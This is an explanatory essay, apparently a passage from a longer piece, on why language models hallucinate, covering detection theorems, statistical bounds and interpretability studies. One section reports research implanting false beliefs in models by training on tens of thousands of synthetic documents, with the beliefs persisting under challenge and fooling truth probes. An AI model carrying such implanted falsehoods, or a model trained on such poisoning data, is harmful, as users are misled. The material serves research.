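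Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed in every such game if and only if an algorithm could work out from the same stream which candidate is the actual world. Computer scientists have studied this identification problem, called language identification in the limit, since E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s. In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized the collections of candidates for which identification is possible, and these collections are quite restricted.

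The problem arises on a hypothetical street with infinitely many houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every house, a model outputs the statement that the door is red. In one candidate world, all the doors are red. In each of the others, only the doors up to some house number are red. The detector receives only true reports of red doors.

After reports on houses 1 to 50, the detector can't distinguish a street with only 50 red doors from one where every door is red. Suppose its first answer is that the model is right. The adversary repeats the same 50 reports until the detector changes its answer, as it eventually must because there might be only 50 red doors. Then the adversary reports on houses 51, 52 and so on until the detector changes back, as it must because all the doors might be red. The adversary can repeat this process forever, so the detector never settles on an answer.

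The general difficulty is that true statements can rule out a candidate world only if it lacks one of them, so they never rule out a world that contains all the truths and some falsehoods as well.

Not every collection of worlds causes this difficulty. Suppose each candidate consists of the multiples of some whole number. The number whose multiples make up K is the smallest member of K, and it will eventually appear in the stream, so a detector that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far will identify K. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an example where detection is impossible, but the error does not affect the theorem.

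Labeled errors change the result. If the stream contains every statement in X, each correctly labeled "true" or "false", a detector can succeed for any countable collection of worlds. It only needs to report a hallucination when the model produces a statement labeled "false". In the street example, one such label on "House 51 has a red door" would be enough.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, in which raters mark some answers as bad. But in their proof every falsehood eventually receives its own label, so the detector never has to generalize from labeled errors to new ones. They leave open how many labels a detector would need and what would happen if some labels were wrong.

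### Corrections and refutations in real text

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their assumptions mostly make the detector's job easier than it would be in practice, so the negative result should carry over. The detector has unlimited computing power and time, its corpus has no errors, and every statement is clearly true or false. But the lack of errors can also make the detector's job harder, because in the example of the guessers, errors made it possible to identify the unreliable writers.

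Real text also contains many negative examples. Encyclopedias list common misconceptions, newspapers print corrections, and textbooks explain why a tempting answer is wrong. In the formal game, "House 51 does not have a red door" could be one of the true statements in K. If the stream eventually included, for every claim, either the claim or its denial, no false candidate world could contain all the truths, and the obstacle would disappear without anyone adding labels.

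Many ordinary sentences also rule out others implicitly. A person has only one birthplace, so a text that gives the right one excludes every other. Ravfogel and colleagues mention that real corpora have this kind of mutual exclusion, which their artificial corpus lacks. Correct text can therefore expose errors such as a hallucinated birthplace, if some document in the corpus gives the right answer.

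The impossibility result applies much better to claims that something exists. Nobody publishes lists of court cases that never took place, so an invented case may contradict nothing in the model's corpus. A detector could rely only on the case's absence from places where it should appear, such as law reports. Refutations are also unevenly distributed, because people seldom refute claims that nobody has made.

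The game's standard of success is also very strict. The detector has to decide whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and it has to be right in every candidate world. A detector that caught 95 percent of a chatbot's false statements would be very useful but could still fail. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a more lenient version for future work, in which the detector only has to determine whether hallucinations are more common than some threshold. Their theorem doesn't rule out an internal signal that is informative but fallible, which is all that the weaker readings of "discriminate" require.

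Refutations can help a model only if it learns something different from "X is not Y" than from "X is Y". Krasheninnikov and colleagues report a small experiment on this in a footnote. They replaced the two random strings with "is" and "is not" and left out the first stage of training. The model learned more from the "is" statements when tested on whom an alias stood for, but not when tested on the person's attributes, such as the country where the person lived. The model may have connected the alias with the person whether or not the sentence contained "not", or it may have learned too little from either kind of sentence for a difference to appear.

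### Training a model on falsehoods

If models treat as true whatever their training documents agree on, researchers should be able to make a model accept a falsehood by writing enough documents that assert it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 supporting documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, a little further on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

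The trained model applied the claims as well as repeating them. For example, it used the higher baking temperature in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates of how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment.

Most of the implanted claims also survived direct challenges. When the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles, it gave the false answer only slightly less often. When a second language model argued against a claim over four turns, the trained model usually kept asserting the claim. When the researchers had only put the claim in the model's standing instructions, without any training, the model often abandoned it in the same test.

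Slocum and colleagues also implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering. No method of making it reason longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, consistently weakened the claims. In one case the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

The hidden states changed along with the answers. The researchers trained a probe on true and false statements about unrelated subjects and applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Whatever the probe measures, its output mostly matched the new documents even though they were false. This is strong evidence against tracking in the strict sense, at least for claims that a corpus asserts consistently.

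The method worked less well on claims that conflicted with basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. In general, the training worked better on false claims to which the model already assigned a higher probability. That initial probability accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

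This is probably because a claim about gravity has consequences throughout physics, and much of what the model had already learned depends on the correct law, while a claim about one golfer's career decision has few such connections. Although the model can't observe a planet, its training gives it some resistance to claims that don't fit with the rest of what it has learned, but not to falsehoods that fit in easily.

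Slocum and colleagues then made the probes' task easier. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to separate the false claims from the true ones, and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the end of the model's original training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes identified as false, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on traces of this.

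In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the documents' sources by citing famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. This made little difference to how far the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests.

This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov's finding that models learn more from reliable sources. But in Krasheninnikov's experiment, one source had repeatedly contradicted other text the model learned from, whereas all of Slocum's documents on a claim agreed with one another. A famous name may matter little when the new documents all agree.

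Of the experiments discussed so far, this one fits Gopnik's argument best. The models learned false representations much as they would have learned true ones, and usually kept them. A person who had never baked and had read only these documents would probably believe the claim about cakes too, but could test it by baking a cake.

### Telling a false belief from a false statement

The last of the three tests concerns false representations in other people's minds. A user who says "I believe that X" may be wrong about X, and the model has to keep what the user believes separate from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this with KaBLE, a set of questions based on 1,000 statements, half true and half false. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the correct answer is yes whether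 or not X is true.

The journal version of the study appeared in November 2025 and covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release, gives average results for models from before May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and for GPT-4o and later models:

| Test | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
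| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction in accuracy on third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that…") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The figures support a narrower conclusion than the press release's title, which suggests that models confuse belief with fact in general. A model that could not tell true beliefs from false ones would acknowledge both equally often. These models' answers depended on whether the belief was true, even though the question did not, because they tended to correct the user instead of answering. The newer models also had almost no trouble with Mary's beliefs, which suggests that they can represent a belief separately from the facts.

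The verification results are also direct evidence against the no-discrimination claim if "discriminate" means only that a model's judgments correlate with the truth. The newer models were right about more than 90% of the false statements. This does not show that they track truth, because the statements were clear-cut and the models may have relied on how familiar each one was.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person test on ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), replacing "believe" with 18 other expressions. With "believe", the models acknowledged true beliefs more often than false ones by 28 percentage points. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but it reversed with "seriously doubt", where the models did 14 points better when the statement was false.

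The five largest models did well on both true and false statements when the user claimed to be 0 to 80 percent confident. When the user claimed to be 100 percent confident, accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model.

Nguyen and Salim examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In about 43 percent of sampled responses, the model mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, these responses were right only 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest. This is only a correlation, so they also varied the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, the models acknowledged 48.3 percent of false beliefs without extra instructions. The figure rose to 80.7 percent with an instruction not to check the facts and fell to 37.2 percent with an instruction to check them.

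The models could therefore do most of the task but often answered a different question. Their errors came largely from distinguishing true from false without being asked to, which is nearly the opposite of the failure Gopnik and her coauthors describe. However, the instruction did not remove all the errors, and Nguyen and Salim did not test any leading closed models.

They also intervened inside the models, reducing each model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of false beliefs that the model acknowledged rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at identifying the same statements as false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The effects in the other nine models were small, mixed or absent.

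## Whether true and false answers come from the same process

A corpus can contain information about what is true that a model may still fail to use when it answers a question. The same-process claim is about how models answer. Shalizi writes that a model does nothing different when it hallucinates, and most of his account is ordinary statistics.

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* starts from the idea that every answer is a sample from the distribution of text that follows the prompt. But most prompts never occur word for word in the corpus, so the model has to estimate this distribution by smoothing, which means borrowing from differently worded contexts that resemble the prompt. Without smoothing, the paper notes, the model could only respond to a new prompt with "NA", the code statisticians use for a missing value.

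Shalizi's notebook begins with a naive version of this account, in which a program keeps the whole corpus, finds passages that resemble the prompt, counts which words followed them and samples from those counts. Real models don't keep their training text, but the naive version is easy to calculate with.

### One sampling step, two birthplaces

Suppose a user asks the naive program where Marie Curie was born. Its invented corpus has 500 sentences about her birthplace, all correctly naming Warsaw. It also has 40 about the birthplaces of other Polish scientists, of which 16 name Warsaw, 12 Kraków, 8 Lviv and 4 Poznań. The program gives each sentence about Curie a weight of 4, because it closely resembles the question, and each of the others a weight of 1.

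The user then asks about an obscure botanist who was born in Lublin. Only one obituary mentions this. It gets a weight of 4, and the 40 sentences about other scientists again get a weight of 1 each. Dividing the weight for each city by the total gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Curie | The botanist |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 0.988 | 0.364 |
| Kraków | 0.006 | 0.273 |
| Lviv | 0.004 | 0.182 |
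| Poznań | 0.002 | 0.091 |
| Lublin | 0 | 0.091 |

To sample an answer, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then goes down the column adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. If it draws 0.5 for both questions, it works normally each time but answers "Warsaw" for Curie, which is true, and "Kraków" for the botanist, which is false.

Removing the randomness wouldn't help. At a very high β the program always picks the most probable city, so it would always be right about Curie and wrong about the botanist. The corpus contains the right answer, but because of the smoothing, 40 sentences about other people outweigh one obituary.

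Real errors can look much like this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The sampling step is the same for Curie and the botanist, but the probabilities it uses are very different. Shalizi's claim is therefore true of the sampling, but it leaves open whether something earlier in the computation separates the two cases.

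### Attention as kernel smoothing

A real model has to smooth without access to its training corpus. In his notebook, Shalizi identifies attention as a form of kernel smoothing, a method that E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed in 1964. He worked this out on his own in 2023 and later found that Tsai and colleagues had published it in 2019.

Kernel smoothing starts from known pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and estimates the output at a new point x₀ as a weighted average:

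ŷ(x₀) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x₀) / Σⱼ K(xⱼ, x₀)

The kernel K measures how similar two points are. The naive program did the same thing with weights of 4 and 1. Attention uses the kernel

K(u, v) = exp(W₁u · W₂v / √d)

where u and v are vectors with d entries, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices that the model learns in training. Engineers call x₀ the query, the xᵢ keys and the yᵢ values. If the exponent is 2 for one earlier token and 0 for another, the weights are about 7.39 and 1, so the average takes 88 percent of its content from the former and 12 percent from the latter. A model runs many such smoothers in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their results.

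However, attention averages over the tokens in the prompt and the answer so far, not over passages in the corpus. When a model processes "The botanist was born in", attention brings information about the botanist to the last position. Whatever the model has kept from other people's biographies in the corpus is in its learned parameters. The smoothing over similar contexts in Shalizi's account happens only indirectly, when different prompts produce similar vectors and therefore similar predictions.

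Kernel smoothing also describes only part of the model. After each attention step, the vectors pass through a feed-forward network, a simpler kind of neural network that processes each position separately. Shalizi points out that such a network, if large enough, can approximate any reasonable function. Those in language models are comparatively narrow, but a model has many of them in sequence. The model uses the same equations for every prompt, but they do little to restrict how its computation can vary between prompts.

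Shalizi doesn't mean the comparison to belittle language models. He writes that researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable. He also considers the distribution of the next symbol a demanding target. A predictor that always gets it right, and can update its state from the last symbol alone, also gets the distribution right any number of symbols ahead. The smallest such predictor reveals a lot about the structure of the process behind the data. He calls it "a fascinating and important question" whether current models contain anything like this, so his claim that true and false answers come from the same process leaves open what the models compute internally.

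### The nearest-neighbor evidence

Shalizi cites one experimental result in support of his claim and calls it "very suggestive". Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a language model something like the naive program's corpus. They ran the trained model over a large collection of text and stored its internal vector for each position, along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system finds the k stored vectors nearest to the current one and turns the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution. It then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

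p(y | x) = λ p_neighbors(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_model(y | x)

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

They tested the system on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. Even with neighbors drawn from text the model had already trained on, the system's perplexity fell by 2.9 points to 15.79. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so this drop is equivalent to giving each correct token about 18 percent more probability. The neighbors helped especially with rare patterns, such as facts.

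The result shows that looking up similar passages is a good way to predict text. It is weaker evidence that the network already looked up similar passages itself, since a network that did this well would have gained little from an added lookup. Khandelwal and colleagues measured predictions rather than false statements, so their experiment does not compare how right and wrong answers arise.

If anything, it suggests that a network's vectors may contain information that is missing from its answers. The system finds the right passage by comparing the model's own vectors. If the vector for a question about the botanist is closest to the one from her obituary, the model has distinguished her from the other scientists, even if it then answers "Kraków". Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that learning which texts are similar is easier than predicting the next word.

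Shalizi also cites a careful follow-up, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), in which Xu and colleagues recovered 55 percent of the improvement without retrieving anything. They did this by combining predictions based on two vectors from the same network, one from its attention layer and one from its feed-forward layer. More than half of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than looking up passages.

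Xu and colleagues also found that an approximate search for neighbors worked better than an exact one, which would be odd if the benefit came from finding the most similar passage. They suggest that errors in the search may keep the system from relying too heavily on particular examples. The improvement also depended on adjusting how sharply the system favors the closest neighbors. These results remove much of the support that Shalizi found for the same-process claim in the earlier experiment, though they don't refute the claim.

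### Dream machines, Mad Libs and borrowed conversations

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made the claim more colorfully in a December 2023 post, which Walker reproduces in full in *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties*. Karpathy writes that "hallucination is all LLMs do" and calls them "dream machines". He says people call a dream a hallucination only when it turns out to be false. He contrasts LLMs with search engines, which return existing documents word for word and so neither dream nor produce anything new.

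Karpathy then separates the language model from the assistant that a company builds around it. He says the assistant does have a hallucination problem and developers should fix it. He suggests remedies that include comparing several answers to the same question and estimating uncertainty from the network's internal activity. Karpathy accepts a version of the same-process claim, but both of these remedies would be useless without some detectable difference in the model between right and wrong answers.

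The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more critical. *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025) discusses an AI-written biography of his friend, the American actor Harry Shearer. The biography was right that Shearer voices characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it called him British and got the bassist's name wrong.

Marcus compares a text that mixes true and false details to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill in the blanks in a story. In his example, the model fills a blank for nationality with "British" because that word often appears near words for actors and comedians. He thinks the same word statistics produced both the true details and the false ones. He sees this as a reason to build a different kind of system, with a database of records and a model of the world, whereas Karpathy would keep the language model, which he calls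 a dream machine, and add safeguards.

Shearer's biography differs from the botanist's case because a lack of data can't explain the error. As Marcus points out, Shearer's nationality was easy to find on Wikipedia. If smoothing caused the error, it overrode a fact in the corpus.

*Please*, a February 2026 blog post by the economist Brad DeLong, proposes a more literal mechanism, in which a chatbot finds a conversation in its training data close to the current one and outputs the next token that the human wrote there. It then repeats the search with the slightly longer text. DeLong had asked a chatbot about Elisabeth Wheatley's Daindreth novels. It listed *Rise of the Sparrows*, a book by another author, as the first volume and invented the titles *Daindreth's Outrider* and *Daindreth's Champion*.

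DeLong admits his mechanism doesn't help him understand where these titles came from. Shalizi's version explains them better, because it averages over many contexts instead of jumping to one. Many fantasy titles consist of a name followed by a heroic occupation, and a model that has learned this pattern can fill it in with a word no one has used for the series. The misplaced *Rise of the Sparrows* is harder to explain this way.

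*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay by a data scientist at the University of Virginia, gives a philosophical version of this view. It argues that even when models produce true sentences, "they do so accidentally", because models learn only how words occur together and have none of the means people use to look for truth or check it.

"Accidentally" is too strong for the answer about Curie. If she had been born in Kraków, people would presumably have written that in the 500 sentences, and the naive program would have given Kraków a probability of 0.986. Its answer depends on where she was born, though only through what people wrote. If the botanist had been born in Kraków, the single obituary would have raised Kraków's probability only from 0.273 to 0.364, and Warsaw, the wrong answer, would have been just as likely. So a true answer about the botanist would owe a lot to luck.

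### What the statistical theorems prove

The worked example depends on invented numbers and a crude program, but Kalai and his coauthors have proved more general results about how often a model that predicts text well must produce falsehoods.

They build on a way of estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and ten are of species that appear only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 10 percent. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

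Kalai and Vempala's theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), applies to what they call arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts these facts, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't read. The theorem does not cover systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, which follow rules that a model can learn.

In their setting, each of the n training documents contains at most one arbitrary fact, every document is true, and the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, although versions of the theorem relax this. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

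hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. In this theorem, a model is calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in natural text.

If M is 20 percent, about 20 percent of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements that weren't in its training data. Almost all such statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

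A model may still have memorized every fact it has read only once. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many other facts the corpus lacks. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact and says that a model has to learn such facts through repetition, but the theorem allows a model to learn them from a single reading.

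The bound is most useful where falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as with lunches or possible book titles. It is no use for birthdays, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes the third term alone 300/364, or about 82 percent.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* fills this gap with a theorem that also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as an answer. For N training examples, of which a share s concern questions that the corpus answers only once,

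error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, s = 20 percent, birthdays as the subject and perfect calibration, the model must give a wrong date at least 18 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20 percent in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

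### From generating statements to classifying them

The theorem about birthdays follows from a more general one, which connects a model's false statements to its ability to recognize valid ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the general theorem in essentially the same form.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test is to classify statements, half of which come from natural text and are valid, while the other half are random errors from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the classifier accepts it as valid, and otherwise it rejects it. Then

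error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in natural text.

A model that has never seen a person's birthday can do no better than give every date a probability of 1/365. This is below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the theorem then implies that the model's error rate is at least 99.7 percent. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7 percent.

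The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false statement that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, but the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The argument for valid statements that the classifier rejects relies on calibration, which requires the model to produce rejected statements about as often as they occur in natural text. There are only |V| valid statements, and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for at most |V|/|E| of its output, and the rest of the rejected statements it produces must be errors.

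The inequality also limits how badly the classifier can do when the model makes few errors:

misclassification rate ≤ (error rate + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

Suppose a calibrated model gets 2 percent of national capitals wrong, and the other two terms are 1 percent each. Its probabilities then misclassify at most 2 percent of the statements in the test, so they must separate valid statements from random errors very well. This contradicts the claim that models don't discriminate, if "discriminate" means that a model's probabilities correlate with validity.

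The result doesn't show that the model tracks truth. The errors in the test are random, so they include few popular misconceptions, and the theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. In a corpus full of myths, the same probabilities would separate what people commonly write from what they don't.

### Which models the theorems cover

The theorems apply to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not just to transformers or next-token prediction. This fits Shalizi's argument, which he says doesn't depend on the details of neural networks. But the theorems constrain only calibrated models, and calibration is mainly a property of base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues show that if a simple rescaling of a model's probabilities would reduce δ, it would also reduce the training penalty, so pretraining tends to make δ small.

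A system that abandons calibration can avoid hallucinating altogether. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Post-training moves models away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Models still hallucinate after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to tests that reward guessing.

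The theorems also leave many errors unexplained. Publishers and authors mention their books in many places, so relatively few titles should appear only once in a large corpus, yet models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database would. The errors about DeLong's Daindreth novels and Shearer's nationality seem to be of the same kind.

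Other errors come from the method a model uses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "two" or "three" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The wrong and right answers came from visibly different procedures, although both models produced their text by sampling tokens.

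In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the later work as "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues report, however, that experiments in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear once.

The theorems give Shalizi good grounds for denying that hallucination is a malfunction. A base model can produce falsehoods because it predicts text well. But Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the no-discrimination claim. They cite studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions, and they find these studies consistent with their theorem. They write that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. Such a model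 would write false sentences about lunches because people write about lunches, whether or not it could tell which sentences were true.

### What sameness would show

Kalai and colleagues say that a language model's hallucinations differ fundamentally from human hallucinations, which are perceptual experiences. The human case is still a useful test of the argument, because seeing and hallucinating may share much of their machinery. Some people who lose their sight see vivid faces or patterns that aren't there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. Presumably their visual system produces these images in much the way it used to produce ordinary ones. Yet many of these people know that the images aren't real. They may notice that a face makes no sound, or that nobody else in the room reacts to it.

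People who are dreaming usually can't tell that the images their brains produce are unreal. A dreamer accepts an impossible kitchen without question. So people whose brains produce images in the same way may or may not be able to tell real from unreal, depending on what else they have to compare the image with and whether they use it. A language model that samples true and false answers in the same way could likewise resemble either the dreamer or the person who knows that the face isn't there.

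The word "process" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a whole program or the steps the program takes on a particular input. A short program might look up a name in a table of birthplaces and return "Warsaw" if the name is missing. Its true and false answers come from the same process in the sense that it runs the same code every time. But it takes one branch when it finds the name and another when it doesn't, and one extra line would make it print a warning whenever the name is missing.

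Language models have no explicit branch of this kind. Every prompt goes through the same layers and the same multiplications. But the numbers differ from prompt to prompt, and some parts of the network may respond strongly to a familiar name and hardly at all to an unfamiliar one. The network might retrieve something specific about Curie but fill the gap for the botanist with what is typical of Polish scientists. Or it might do much the same thing for both, with less to go on for the botanist. The sampling rule is the same under both explanations, so we can only settle which is right by examining the hidden states and the connections between them.

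## What happens inside the network when it recalls a fact or invents one

Researchers know most about what a network does when it gets a fact right. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". This prompt contains a subject, Beats Music, and a relation, ownership. The model has to supply the missing attribute of the subject, "Apple", from its parameters.

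They found that this typically takes three steps:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward networks enrich the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, adding information about many of the subject's attributes.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last token uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's hidden state.

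To locate these steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 percent, while blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in somewhat earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 percent.

They also converted the subject's hidden state at each layer into a ranked list of tokens. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

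The enriched hidden state is a collection of associations, and some of them are misleading. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's associations included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The third step could presumably extract a wrong association in the same way as a right one. But Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers, so they could not say whether errors arise this way.

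### Errors with and without a strong association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguish false answers that draw on associations a model has learned from false answers that don't. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". A model could use this association to write that Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as true, or that he was born there, which is false. (Obama actually taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the example works just as well with "taught".) They call the false answer about Obama an associated hallucination. A model that has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland, merely because Portland is a plausible city. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

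They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's figures were 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

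Cheang and colleagues describe recall slightly differently from Geva's group, with early layers enriching the subject's representation, middle layers carrying it to the last token, and upper layers extracting the attribute. Associated errors resembled correct answers at every stage. In associated errors, the hidden states at the person's name were about as long as in correct answers, while in unassociated errors they were about 5 percent shorter in the middle layers. Attention also carried much more information from the name to the last token in correct answers and associated errors than in unassociated errors.

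As a result, the last-token hidden states for unassociated errors stayed fairly similar to one another, presumably because they mainly reflected the wording of the question. Their average cosine similarity at layer 25 was about 0.5, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average was about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, because each hidden state contained more information about a particular person.

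Cheang and colleagues then trained and tested several detectors. For Llama, these were the AUROC scores for telling each kind of error from correct answers:

| Information the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
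| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which come from outside the model, identified unassociated errors almost as well as its hidden states did. Much of the information the hidden states carry about these errors may therefore reflect how well known the person is. For associated errors, page views and answer probabilities were useless, but the last-token score of 0.69 was reliably above chance. The hidden states therefore held some information distinguishing these errors from correct answers, but too little for a dependable detector.

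Training the model to decline gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82 percent of new questions on which it had made unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those on which it had made associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent for questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it instead to refuse questions on which it had made associated errors, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

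Associated errors were also more common for famous people. Among the least popular subjects, 5 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 1 percent were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, therefore made up about 29 percent of errors on the most popular subjects, but only about 1 percent on the least popular. Cheang and colleagues point out that if people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors may be a large part of what users encounter.

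These results come from four simple relations and two small open models with no training beyond pretraining. A more serious problem is that Cheang and colleagues define associated errors by the effect of blocking attention to the name, so it is not surprising that attention to the name matters in these errors. They acknowledge this, and reply that associated errors also resembled correct answers when they altered the hidden states at the name or at the last token, which they had not done to label the errors.

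This answer is only partly convincing. Attention is the only way for information to move between tokens, so if blocking attention to a name hardly changes an answer, altering the hidden states at that name is unlikely to change it much either. The detection scores are better evidence. The labeling did not prevent probes from detecting some other difference between associated errors and correct answers, yet they detected only a small one.

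The correct answers are probably a mixed group too. The threshold was their average dependence on the name, so some of them must have depended on it less than the associated errors did. Some may have been lucky guesses, which a network could produce in much the same way as unassociated errors.

### How a network registers an unfamiliar name

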